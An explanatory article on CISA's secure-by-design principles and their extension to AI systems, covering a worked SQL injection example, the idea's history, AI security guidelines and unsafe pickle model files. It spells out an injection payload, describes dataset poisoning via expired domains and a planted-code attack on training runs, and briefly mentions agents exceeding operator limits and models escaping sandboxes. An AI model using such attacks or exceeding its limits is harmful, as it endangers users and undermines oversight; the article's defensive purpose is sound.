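# Secure by Design for AI Systems: CISA's Principles and the Obstacles to Adopting Them

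## What secure by design means and how the idea reached CISA

Secure by design is the principle that technology makers, rather than their customers, should carry the main burden of keeping products secure, starting with the first design decision. Software makers have often instead shipped a product, learned of its flaws when researchers or criminals found them, and sent out fixes that customers must install at their own expense. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend government networks and critical infrastructure, turned the principle into a campaign in April 2023 and extended it to artificial intelligence later that year.

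CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), co-signed by nine other US and foreign agencies, opened the campaign. The agencies call a product secure by design if its maker has built it in a way that "reasonably protects" against attackers who try to reach devices, data and connected infrastructure. Writing the software in a language that rules out a common kind of bug is one way to do this. A product is secure by default if it is safe to use as delivered, with the important protections, such as strong login checks, switched on at no extra charge.

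### A login form, worked through

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that an attacker can exploit. SQL injection is one of the best-known kinds, and an example shows how it works and what CISA wants makers to do about it.

Suppose that a web shop asks visitors for a name and a password. Behind the form, the shop's program pastes the two entries into a command written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. When a customer named Alice logs in, the database receives this:

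`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'rose42'`

If the database finds a matching row, the program lets her in. An attacker who does not know her password types `alice' -- ` in the name field and leaves the password empty. The command becomes:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' -- ' AND password = ''`

The attacker's quotation mark closes the name early, and the two hyphens turn the rest of the line, including the password test, into a comment that the database ignores. The database returns Alice's row, and the program logs the attacker in as Alice. With other entries, an attacker could copy, alter or delete the shop's data. These attacks work because the program joins the developer's command and the visitor's text into one string without marking where one ends and the other begins.

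The quick repair is a patch, a correction that the maker issues and customers install. A developer might change the login query so that it rejects any name with a quotation mark. That stops this attack, but it also locks out customers with names like O'Brien, and it doesn't protect the search box, the order form or the password-reset page, whose queries may paste in text the same way. Each query that does is a separate vulnerability. When somebody finds one, it typically gets its own CVE record, a public identifier and description of one known flaw in one product, and its own patch, which every customer must install before attackers exploit the flaw.

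The more thorough repair is to write the command with placeholders:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?`

Programmers call this a parameterized query. The database receives the command first and fixes its structure, then receives the visitor's entries separately as plain values, so no entry can rewrite the command. The database now treats `alice' -- ` as a name, which matches no customer. If the maker uses parameterized queries for every query in the product, it removes a whole vulnerability class, which is a group of flaws with the same root cause. A public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), gives each class a number, and SQL injection is CWE-89.

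CISA and the FBI (2024), in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*, urged makers to take the second course. Some developers instead try to remove suspicious characters from the input, but the agencies warned that such filters are brittle, hard to enforce across a large product and often easy to bypass. To avoid relying on each programmer's memory, they wanted makers to give developers code libraries in which the safe way of writing a query is the default, and to check new code for violations before it enters the product. These checks matter because one careless query makes the product vulnerable again. CISA's *Product Security Bad Practices* adds the option of a library that generates parameterized queries automatically. Placeholders can stand for values but not for the names of tables or columns, so the few queries that build those names from user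 input need separate care.

The alert was prompted by an attack on MOVEit Transfer, Progress Software's file-exchange product for organisations. Progress patched three critical vulnerabilities between 31 May and 15 June 2023, and during that period the criminal group Cl0p claimed responsibility for exploiting them. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites the security company Emsisoft's count of 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people affected. CISA and the FBI pointed out that the database MySQL had offered the mechanism needed to prevent such flaws since 2004, and that critics had called SQL injection an "unforgivable" vulnerability since at least 2007. It was still on the CWE programme's 2023 lists of the most dangerous and most stubborn weaknesses, even though the industry at large had long known how to prevent it.

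The core claim of secure by design is that a large share of vulnerabilities come from a small number of root causes, so a software maker does more by removing a cause than by fixing the vulnerabilities it produces. SQL injection is one such cause, and errors in how programs use computer memory are a larger one. Jen Easterly (2023) noted in *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, a speech she gave as CISA's director, that memory errors make up around two thirds of known software vulnerabilities. Older languages such as C and C++ leave it to the programmer to avoid these errors, while languages such as Rust, Go and Java largely prevent them.

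The number of new vulnerabilities strengthens the case for secure by design, because no customer can assess so many one at a time. *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency counted 42,595 new vulnerability disclosures between July 2024 and June 2025, 27% more than in the year before. The count is a poor measure of how badly makers build, though. CISA and its partners caution against holding a high number of CVE records against a company, since a company that searches its own code diligently will also publish more of them.

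The argument is weaker where engineers have no equivalent of the parameterized query, and the agencies concede that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities. Designers therefore also plan for the flaws they miss, and three more terms describe how they do so.

A threat model describes who might attack a product, what they would want and which routes they could take. For the web shop, it would start from the fact that anyone on the internet can type anything into the login form. Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs. If the login page's database account can read customer records but cannot change orders, an attacker cannot change orders through the login form. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not open the whole system. The shop might ask for a code from the customer's phone before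 it ships goods to a new address, so that an attacker inside Alice's account could not have goods sent there without the code.

### The idea before 2023

Most of this vocabulary is decades old. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the classic version in 1975, when many people had begun to share the same large computers and needed to keep their files apart. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* uses "security" to mean the techniques that control who may use or modify a computer or the information in it. Its opening section, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, explains why security is hard to achieve. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it would require showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. Testers had also managed to write programs that reached information they had no right to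 see in every general-purpose system they had tried to break into.

Saltzer and Schroeder knew of no complete method for building large systems without such flaws. In its place they offered eight principles drawn from experience:

- Keep the design simple and small, because flaws that open unwanted paths do not show up in normal use and somebody has to find them by inspection.
- Refuse access unless a rule permits it (fail-safe defaults).
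- Check every access to every object.
- Do not rely on keeping the design secret.
- Where feasible, require two keys instead of one.
- Give every program and user the least privilege that the job requires.
- Minimise the mechanisms that all users share.
- Make the protection easy enough that people use it correctly without thinking.

CISA's version still relies heavily on Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning about defaults. If a scheme grants access only by explicit permission, a design mistake tends to shut out someone who should get in, and that person complains. If the scheme lists what to forbid, a mistake tends to let in someone who should be kept out, and perhaps nobody notices. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the safer approach with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. For the same reason, a parameterized query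 is preferable to a filter, which has to list every dangerous input in advance.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about engineering and left open who should bear its cost. That question became prominent at Microsoft a quarter of a century later, after a run of attacks had embarrassed the company. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) names Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You". On 15 January 2002 Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates sent all full-time staff a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. Gates admitted that Microsoft had made its products attractive by adding features, and wrote that when staff now had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". He wanted products to emphasise security "right out of the box" and eventually to be so secure that customers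 never had to worry about it.

Gates gave a commercial reason for this. He wrote that the features would not matter unless customers trusted the software, and Microsoft's new .NET platform depended on that trust. So the memo is an early example of a software maker taking on the burden of security, though no law required it, when poor security threatened its sales.

Contemporaries were wary of the memo. The Register scoffed at its example of good work, a change to the email program Outlook, and said the change had followed years of public humiliation. *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), which the security expert Bruce Schneier published on his website, made the more lasting objection that a company has to earn trust and that progress towards trustworthiness is much harder to measure than speed or a list of features.

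Microsoft spent money on the change. A conference slide, USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): "Trustworthy Computing"*, cites a New York Times report from the week of the memo that 7,000 programmers would stop development for February 2002 to take security training. The company then turned its new practices into the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security tasks that product teams carry out at each stage of development. According to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the process began with Windows, and when the company extended it to other teams, they complained that it suited Windows better than their own products. Microsoft kept a single process but let the requirements vary by product. This is the company's own account, and it shows that a large software maker can reorganise its engineering around security, but it doesn't measure how much safer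 customers became.

### What CISA is and what it can compel

Congress created CISA in 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA influences software makers almost entirely through persuasion. Under the statutes listed in its *Resources for Lawyers*, CISA shares information about threats with companies, gives them technical help and responds to incidents when they ask. The list includes a programme for regulating high-risk chemical plants, but no power to set security requirements for commercial software. CISA also coordinates partnerships with private owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, across 16 sectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes these partnerships as voluntary.

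CISA can issue orders only to the civilian agencies of the federal executive branch, which it does through binding operational directives. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered those agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities within set times, explaining that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on those who have not installed it. The directive does not apply to federal contractors, as the law firm Wiley noted in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), although agencies must review their contracts with those who run or support their systems. CISA's acting director said only that it "strongly encourages" everyone else to take similar action, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

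Federal agencies do not always follow even CISA's binding orders. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that the department's inspector general found that more than 75% of federal civilian agencies had missed a deadline for securing their cloud services, and that CISA lacked the power to make them comply.

A 2022 law gives CISA one new regulatory power over companies, but it covers how they report attacks, not how they design products. Once CISA's rule under this law takes effect, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule, and the White House was still reviewing the text on 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).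 Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

These powers all apply to organisations that use technology. An agency with only these powers can require a federal department to install a patch, but it cannot require the software's maker to write software that needs fewer patches.

### Why CISA took up the idea

By early 2023 CISA's leaders had concluded that the problem lay with technology makers. On 1 February Easterly and Eric Goldstein, head of the agency's cybersecurity division, wrote in Foreign Affairs that the incentives for developing and selling technology had come to outweigh customer safety, according to Nextgov's *CISA Director Calls Out Industry Using Consumers as Cyber 'Crash Test Dummies'* (2023). Easterly made the case at length at Carnegie Mellon University on 27 February. The timing suited the White House, which was about to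 publish a new National Cybersecurity Strategy, as The Record's *Tech manufacturers are leaving the door open for Chinese hacking, Easterly warns* noted.

The title of the speech, *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, plays on Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book that accused American carmakers of resisting safety features. Easterly's main comparison was between software and cars. For the first half of the twentieth century, she said, people blamed accidents on bad drivers. Today every new car has seat belts and airbags, and no buyer would pay extra for them. In her view, software was still in the earlier period, and its makers were using their customers as "crash test dummies". After a break-in, people blame the company that failed to install a patch and seldom ask why the product needed so many patches.

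Easterly complained that customers pay for patching and for the damage when they patch too late. They often also pay for protections, such as activity logs and stronger login checks, that makers sell as extras. She said the burden falls hardest on small organisations, which know least about the threat and can do least about it. She mentioned a school district that had to shut down and a 160-year-old college that closed for good after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up an organisation's data and demand payment.

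To explain why people put up with this, Easterly borrowed the phrase "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had used it to describe how NASA's staff grew used to departing from their own safety rules before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Her example from software was "Patch Tuesday", the monthly date on which Microsoft and others release fixes, which the industry now treats as routine.

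The speech also cited figures on the use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Apple, which made it the default, reported that 95% of iCloud users had it switched on. The share was below 3% at Twitter and only about a quarter among Microsoft's business customers. These companies serve different people for different purposes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the default setting, but differences among customers alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

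The comparison with cars fits best on the question of who can fix the problem, since a school can no more rewrite its file-transfer software than a driver can redesign a steering column. It fits less well on testing. A crash test is informative because the physics of a collision stay the same, whereas attackers study each defence and look for a way round it, a difficulty Saltzer and Schroeder had identified in 1975. Three CISA officials made a similar concession in a blog post that April, writing that software has no laws of physics or centuries of building codes to hold developers to safe practice. They also acknowledged that secure by design was not a new idea, and listed many reasons why the industry had not adopted it, from the demand for rapid new features to the need to keep old products working. They thought economic incentives were a factor in all of them.

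The comparison with cars is most awkward for CISA when it comes to regulation. Easterly acknowledged that regulation had played a significant part in making cars safer, though she called it "not a panacea" for software, and CISA had no power to regulate software makers. She pointed instead to the government's purchasing power, public credit for companies that did well, and new laws that would make companies liable for carelessly built products. The National Cybersecurity Strategy took up the liability proposal days later. Easterly also conceded that many attacks, if not most, go unreported, so nobody could reliably estimate the harm that unsafe products do.

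### Security and AI safety

Easterly spoke throughout of "safety" and "unsafe" technology, and CISA's papers do the same. Readers from the AI field can easily misread the word "safety". In a footnote to the April 2023 paper, CISA and its partners limit it to raising security standards to protect customers from malicious cyber activity, so it always refers to protection against an attacker.

AI safety, as researchers generally use the term, is broader than AI security because it covers harm from AI systems whether or not anyone attacks them. Examples include a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose to a patient, a model that helps a user plan a crime, and a system that pursues a goal its developers never intended. A company could follow all of CISA's advice and still sell a product with any of these faults. The two fields overlap, though. An intruder who steals a model's weights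 (the numbers learned in training) can retrain it to drop the restraints its developers built in.

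## What CISA's principles ask of companies that make AI

In the April 2023 paper, CISA and its partners set out three principles for software makers: take ownership of customers' security, be radically transparent, and build the leadership to do both. Hundreds of people, companies and trade associations sent comments, and the most common request was for more detail. In October 2023, CISA and 17 partner organisations published a longer edition, which explains each principle and lists the evidence makers could publish to show they follow it.

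In the October edition, the agencies also added one paragraph on AI, stating that the paper covers makers of AI systems and models and that the three principles "apply to all AI systems". They expected some detailed practices would have to change for AI, but didn't say which.

In both editions, the agencies tell makers to treat product security as "a critical prerequisite to features and speed to market". This is stricter than making security a priority, which a company could still decide matters less than a launch date. A company that follows this guidance holds a product back until the security work is done. For an AI company, that could mean delaying a new model while a competitor releases one.

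The agencies soften this rule elsewhere in the paper. They allow existing products to become secure by design over several versions and makers to depart from their plans in exceptional situations, and they acknowledge that few companies can adopt all the recommended practices at once. They also concede that development may cost more, though they expect makers to save on patches later.

To see what the principles mean for AI, suppose the maker of the web shop's software adds an AI assistant that runs on a language model rented from another company. The assistant answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and can issue refunds.

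### Taking ownership of customers' security

Under the first principle, a company judges itself by what happens to its customers, regardless of how much it has spent on security. CISA and its partners divide the work into three parts. The company removes weaknesses from the product's design and code. It adds the features customers need to protect themselves, such as multi-factor authentication and activity logs. It also chooses default settings that are safe from the first day.

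Much of the agencies' criticism concerns hardening guides, which list the settings a customer must change to make a product safe. Many customers don't know these guides exist or lack the expertise to follow them, and attackers can read them as lists of weak points. The agencies want makers to ship products with safe settings and write a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each one. A product running in an unsafe state should keep warning the customer, as a car chimes until the driver buckles up.

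The shop's assistant would therefore arrive with automatic refunds switched off, so an employee would have to approve each refund. The loosening guide would warn the owner that switching them on could let a customer who tricks the assistant take money before any employee notices. The shop would also get a log of every order the assistant looked up and every refund it issued, at no extra charge.

To show that they follow this principle, makers can run field tests to see how customers set up the product and whether its protections withstand realistic attacks. The agencies want makers to report the results regularly, with anonymised data that researchers can use. After a break-in, some makers point out that the customer had not switched on a certain feature. The agencies want these makers to say whether the feature would have prevented the break-in and, if so, to consider turning it on by default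 at no charge. The assistant's maker might report how many shops turned on automatic refunds and how often somebody abused them, from which customers would learn much more than from the number of security engineers it employs.

### Publishing the evidence

The agencies call the second principle "radical" transparency because few software makers publish much about how they build their products. Among other things, they want makers to publish:

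- a vulnerability disclosure policy, which permits outsiders to test the maker's products, protects them from legal action if they keep to its terms, and lets them publish what they find after a set time;
- complete CVE records that name the vulnerability class, along with an account of what the maker did about the whole class;
- a high-level threat model that covers the maker's own development systems as well as the product in use;
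- figures on how many customers use multi-factor authentication, how many run the latest version, and which permissions they have granted but never use;
- a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components a product contains, so that customers can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

The agencies want the last item to cover the data and models used in AI. The assistant's SBOM would name the language model and its version, the code libraries around it and any datasets the maker used to train the model further. If the model's supplier announced a flaw in one version, the shop could see at once whether it was running that version. The SBOM is less useful for training data, because customers can look up a software library in the public database of CVE records but have no comparable catalogue of corrupted datasets.

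Figures on unused permissions are particularly useful for AI. If they show that an assistant can read every customer's address and payment history but only uses order numbers, the maker should remove the assistant's access to the addresses and payment histories.

The agencies respond to the usual objection, that this openness helps attackers, by saying that attackers already manage well without the information and that customers and other makers gain more from it. They cite no study here, but the reply fits Saltzer and Schroeder's advice not to rely on keeping a design secret. It also allows for some secrets. An AI company can publish its threat model and still keep its model weights secret.

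### Putting executives in charge

Under the third principle, which the October edition calls "lead from the top", a maker should publicly name a senior executive who is responsible for secure by design and has the power to change what the company invests in. The agencies also suggest regular reports to the board, a section on product security in the annual report, and promotion and bonus rules that reward staff for making the product safer as well as for adding features.

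Some readers had asked why this principle was necessary if a company already followed the other two. The agencies answer that a company's mission, values and culture affect its products and depend heavily on the people at the top. They quote the quality expert J. M. Juran, who wrote that in every company he knew that had become a leader in quality, the top managers had personally led the effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Juran was describing companies that succeeded, and the quotation doesn't show how many others failed with equally committed managers. It does suggest that executive leadership is necessary, even if it isn't enough.

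For an AI company, the principle matters most when a launch date is close. If the security team finds that the assistant can leak other customers' orders, someone has to decide whether to postpone the release. A named executive with authority over the schedule can make that decision, and if the product ships anyway, outsiders know whom to ask why.

### Lai and Spring's argument that AI is software

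Two CISA officials had explained in August 2023 why they thought secure by design carries over to AI. Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, complained of the "mysticism" in discussions of AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI is a type of software. It processes data and uses statistical reasoning to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions.
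2. Engineers already have accepted practices for designing, testing, maintaining and retiring software securely, so AI teams should follow them. Lai and Spring thought that AI teams too often avoided these practices and so ran up technical debt, the later cost of shortcuts taken to ship sooner.
3. AI also has security problems of its own. An attacker can, for example, craft an input that makes a model misread what a camera sees, so that a car misbehaves or a security system misses an object.
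4. These problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can try to fool the model, but can also break into the computer that runs it and change the output there. If that computer has a well-known flaw, a model that is harder to fool will not keep the attacker out.

The first two steps establish that ordinary practices apply to AI, though not that they are enough. Lai and Spring accepted this, since they expected some practices, such as those for managing data, to need additions. The fourth step matters most because it identifies where an AI company should begin. It is persuasive when breaking in is easier than fooling the model, but weaker when an attacker can reach the model without breaking in. It is therefore less clear that the step holds for language models, which take in text from almost anyone.

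Lai and Spring drew several demands from the argument, the first about the files in which developers store and share models. Some formats allow a file to contain code that runs when a program loads it, so opening a downloaded model can run a stranger's code. Lai and Spring wanted the software that processes these files to block such code, and wanted developers to write that software in memory-safe languages.

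They also wanted AI engineers to adopt vulnerability identifiers such as CVE records. Without them, two customers with the same faulty model have no common name for the fault, and neither can easily tell whether the maker has fixed it. The format suits flaws in code libraries, which usually have a list of affected versions and a version that fixes the flaw. It suits a model that misreads crafted images less well, because the maker may only be able to make the error less likely.

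They think SBOMs should include models and everything the models depend on, including data. The October white paper took the same position two months later.

Lai and Spring's last demand was that AI systems respect basic privacy principles by default. Attackers can sometimes recover parts of a model's training data by querying the model. Lai and Spring concluded that a "risk-neutral" policy would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to its training data. Taken literally, this would bar companies from training a public chatbot on their customers' private messages.

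### The 2023 guidelines, stage by stage

In November 2023 CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which makes recommendations for the whole life of an AI system. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations that contributed. According to CISA, 23 cybersecurity organisations put their names to the document, which applies to all types of AI system, not only the most advanced models.

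The agencies place the main responsibility on whoever provides an AI component. Users, including companies that build the component into their own products, usually cannot see enough of it to judge the risks. If the provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users about it and advise them on safe use. In the shop example, the company that supplies the language model should do this for the maker of the assistant, which should do the same for the shop.

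**Design.** Before writing any code, the assistant's maker would ask whether AI suits the task. It would then model the threats, including what could happen to users and wider society if the model behaved unexpectedly. The agencies want makers to restrict the actions a model can trigger, if necessary with safeguards that don't use AI. For the assistant, ordinary code could refuse any refund above $50, whatever the model's output. A maker that imports an external model should scan it and run it in isolation, as it would any untrusted program. Users should have to opt in to the riskier capabilities.

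**Development.** The agencies ask AI makers to hold suppliers to the standards they apply to their other software, and to have an alternative ready for critical systems in case a supplier falls short. Makers are also asked to document where the training data came from, what the model is for, how it might fail, and the prompts, which are the written instructions that steer the model. Prompts are included because changing a sentence in one can alter the product as much as changing a line of code. The agencies class logs as sensitive data, which makes sense for an assistant whose logs would be full of names, addresses and complaints. They expect that AI makers will have a lot of technical debt and ask them to track it.

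**Deployment.** Someone can steal a model by copying its weights, and may also be able to reconstruct much of what it does by sending it many questions and studying the answers. The maker should guard against copying with strict access controls on the files, and against reconstruction by monitoring the service through which customers reach the model. As soon as training ends, the maker should compute and share a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file, so that recipients can check that they have the genuine one. The maker should release the system only after a security evaluation, such as red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

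**Operation.** Once customers are using the assistant, the agencies want its maker to log what goes into it and watch its output for sudden or gradual changes. They also want automatic updates on by default, as they do for other software. But while a security patch rarely changes how a database answers a query, a new AI model may behave differently across the whole product. An assistant that refused to discuss other people's orders last week might start discussing them after an update. The agencies therefore tell makers to test a major change to the data, model or prompts as if it were a new version, and to let customers try it first.

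SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the document a "curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held precepts. Much of the document does repeat them, as one would expect if Lai and Spring were right that AI is software. The advice on prompts, on reconstructing a model by questioning it, and on updates that change behaviour has less precedent.

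### What later guidance added

The US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and five partners followed up with *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which advises organisations that run another company's AI model on their own systems. The agencies tell them to require a threat model from the developer, to inspect an imported model in a separate environment before using it, and to be able to return quickly to the last version that worked. They also recommend that outside experts attack the system before it goes live. Their strictest advice is to keep model weights in isolated storage that only a few people can open, with two of them needed each time. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar two-key rule in 1975.

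This leaves customers with a lot of work, which conflicts with the idea that makers should carry the main burden. Some of that work is unavoidable, because a developer cannot secure someone else's servers. The agencies also advise customers to prefer systems that are secure by design. But a small firm has little leverage to demand a threat model from a large AI company, so in practice it depends on the company being willing to publish one.

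Two documents from 2025 covered areas in which AI differs more from other software. In May, the NSA, CISA and their partners published *AI Data Security*, on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. One attack it describes exploits the way developers share very large datasets, often as lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pages or images. If a listed site lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and put different material at the same address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards then trains on the attacker's version. The agencies recommend that the people who compile a dataset attach a hash to each item, so that users can detect the switch.

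In December 2025 CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and other agencies issued principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and water plants. A wrong output in these settings can injure people. The agencies want human operators to stay responsible for safety and plants to be able to keep running safely if the AI fails. They advise against leaving safety decisions to language models. They also encourage plant operators to ask suppliers where AI is used in their products, because a supplier may add it to equipment that a plant already uses.

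AI agents are systems in which a model carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser, files or email. The shop's assistant is a simple agent, because it can issue refunds. In May 2026 agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies sort the risks into five groups: an agent's privileges, its design and configuration, its behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and the difficulty of establishing who is accountable. Among the design practices they recommend is giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, as GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports. A company can then trace an action to the agent that took it and withdraw that agent's access without disturbing the others.

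The agencies are very cautious about what agents should do. In its announcement, CISA (2026) told organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) also recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Organisations should also consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task before handing it to an agent. Until standards mature, the agencies want companies to prioritise being able to contain and undo an agent's mistakes over efficiency. Under this advice, the shop could let its assistant explain the returns policy, but it would have to think hard before letting the assistant read customer records or pay out money, which are the tasks a shop would be most likely to buy it for.

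In October 2026, US agencies issued voluntary guidance for companies that train the most advanced models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes recommendations for strengthening sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models, so that a model cannot escape. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten practices, including notifying the government, for incidents in which an agent exceeds its operator's limits when neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. This guidance goes beyond CISA's original definition of secure by design, which covered only protection against attackers.

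### NIST's profile and the British code

Two other documents cover many of the same topics more formally. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of general practices that CISA's white papers cite throughout. In July 2024 NIST published a supplement for generative AI and other large models, SP 800-218A, which goes through the framework task by task and adds what AI requires. For example, developers should check training data for signs of poisoning or tampering before they use it, and protect model weights from theft and alteration. NIST also rates the priority of each task, which helps teams that cannot do everything at once. The supplement covers developing models and integrating them into other software, but not how organisations deploy and run the finished systems.

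The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. It builds on the 2023 guidelines, which the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* also lists among its references. The code's 13 principles cover a system through to the end of its life, when the company has to dispose of the model and its data securely. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223.

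The two differ mostly in who can use them. NIST wrote for engineers who already work with its framework and need to know what to add. The British code is more useful to a buyer or an auditor, because it says who is responsible for each duty, such as the developer or the organisation that operates the system. It also separates what a company "shall" do to comply from what it "should" do. For example, a developer that passes a model on to others shall release cryptographic hashes for it, and an assessor can check whether it has. Both documents are voluntary in themselves.

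### Which requirements an outsider could check

CISA and its partners wanted makers to publish evidence that would convince even sceptical customers. One test of the guidance is therefore whether a customer, a journalist or an independent researcher could tell that a maker had failed to follow it. The table applies this test to some of the main requirements.

| Requirement | What an outsider could check | What would remain unknown |
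|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Whether it exists, covers AI models and protects researchers | How seriously the maker treats the reports it receives |
| Security logs at no extra charge | The price list and the product itself | Whether the logs would be enough to investigate a real attack |
| SBOM with models and data | Whether customers receive one | Whether the list of training data is complete |
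| Hashes of model files | Whether a downloaded file matches the hash | Whether the training data was sound in the first place |
| Opt-in for risky capabilities | The settings of a new account | Whether users understand the warnings |
| Security evaluation before release | Whether the maker publishes the results | What the testers had no time or permission to try |
| Isolated storage for model weights | Almost nothing | Whether the maker does it at all |

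The disclosure policy is among the easiest requests to check, and CISA included it in the voluntary pledge it launched for software makers in May 2024. Secure storage of model weights is among the hardest to check, although a theft could do more damage than a missing policy. If companies were judged only by counting their published documents, one that published its policies before securing its weights would rank above a rival that had done the reverse. The agencies themselves wrote that no single piece of evidence proves that a maker has a sound security programme.

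Other requirements are so vague that almost any company could say it meets them. In the 2023 guidelines, NCSC and CISA ask makers to apply "appropriate checks and sanitisation" to inputs, "appropriate restrictions" to the actions that a model can trigger and, if necessary, "effective guardrails" around its output. The requirement to be "confident" that AI suits the task is even vaguer, because it describes a state of mind.

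The guidelines are vague because they have to serve both the maker of a spam filter and the maker of a system that helps doctors read X-rays, and a precise rule for one would often be wrong for the other. It is better for makers to be precise in their own published commitments. Unlike "appropriate restrictions", a commitment that "the assistant cannot refund more than $50 without an employee's approval" can be tested. A researcher with the shop's permission could place a $60 order, try to talk the assistant into refunding it, and report the result. The threat models and roadmaps that CISA wants makers to publish would be most useful if they included testable commitments like this one.

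Buyers can also ask AI vendors for information that the vendors have not published. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) includes a list of security questions for AI vendors. A buyer could ask who has access to the model weights, or whether the vendor trains on its customers' conversations. The buyer would still have only the vendor's word, so one that needs more certainty would have to negotiate a right to inspect the vendor's systems or insist on an independent audit.

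## Ordinary software weaknesses in AI products

If Lai and Spring are right that AI is software, engineers should already know how to remove the causes of many security failures at AI companies. Examples include failures involving model files, servers, code libraries and the connectors that link models to other programs. In each case, security depends heavily on whether the safe option is the default.

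### Model files that can run code

Developers save a trained model as a file so that others can download and run it. For years the usual format was pickle, which comes with the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the model. The instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer, so a pickle file can carry the untrusted code that Lai and Spring wanted loading software to block. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that the danger has been publicly known since 2011.

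Formats that hold only data remove the problem. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, released one called Safetensors in September 2022. A Safetensors file contains a header describing the model's arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, with no instructions for the loading program to carry out. A parameterized query protects a database in much the same way, since outsiders can supply values but not commands. Safetensors is less flexible than Pickle, which can store almost any Python object. A Safetensors file stores only the weights, so the code that uses them must be supplied separately.

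PyTorch, the main framework for building models, kept pickle but restricted it. In November 2022 its developers added a loader that refuses to call any function outside a short approved list. They left it off by default, so users had to know about it and turn it on. They did not make it the default until November 2024, for version 2.6 onwards. The announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, called the old behaviour "inherently unsafe" and mentioned an intern at ByteDance who had attacked the company's training runs by planting code in saved models. The new default stopped some existing programs from loading their models, which may be one reason the change took two years.

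Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files in March 2025. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Use of pickle has probably fallen more slowly than these figures suggest, because the earlier count included old models as well as new ones. Still, most people who publish popular new models now choose other formats. By April 2026, Safetensors had become the default format for sharing models on the site, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

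Older models and the code around them are changing more slowly. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. Some library maintainers deal with this by turning off the restriction in their own code. Flair, a text-processing library, does this, so developers who load a model through it lose the protection without choosing to.

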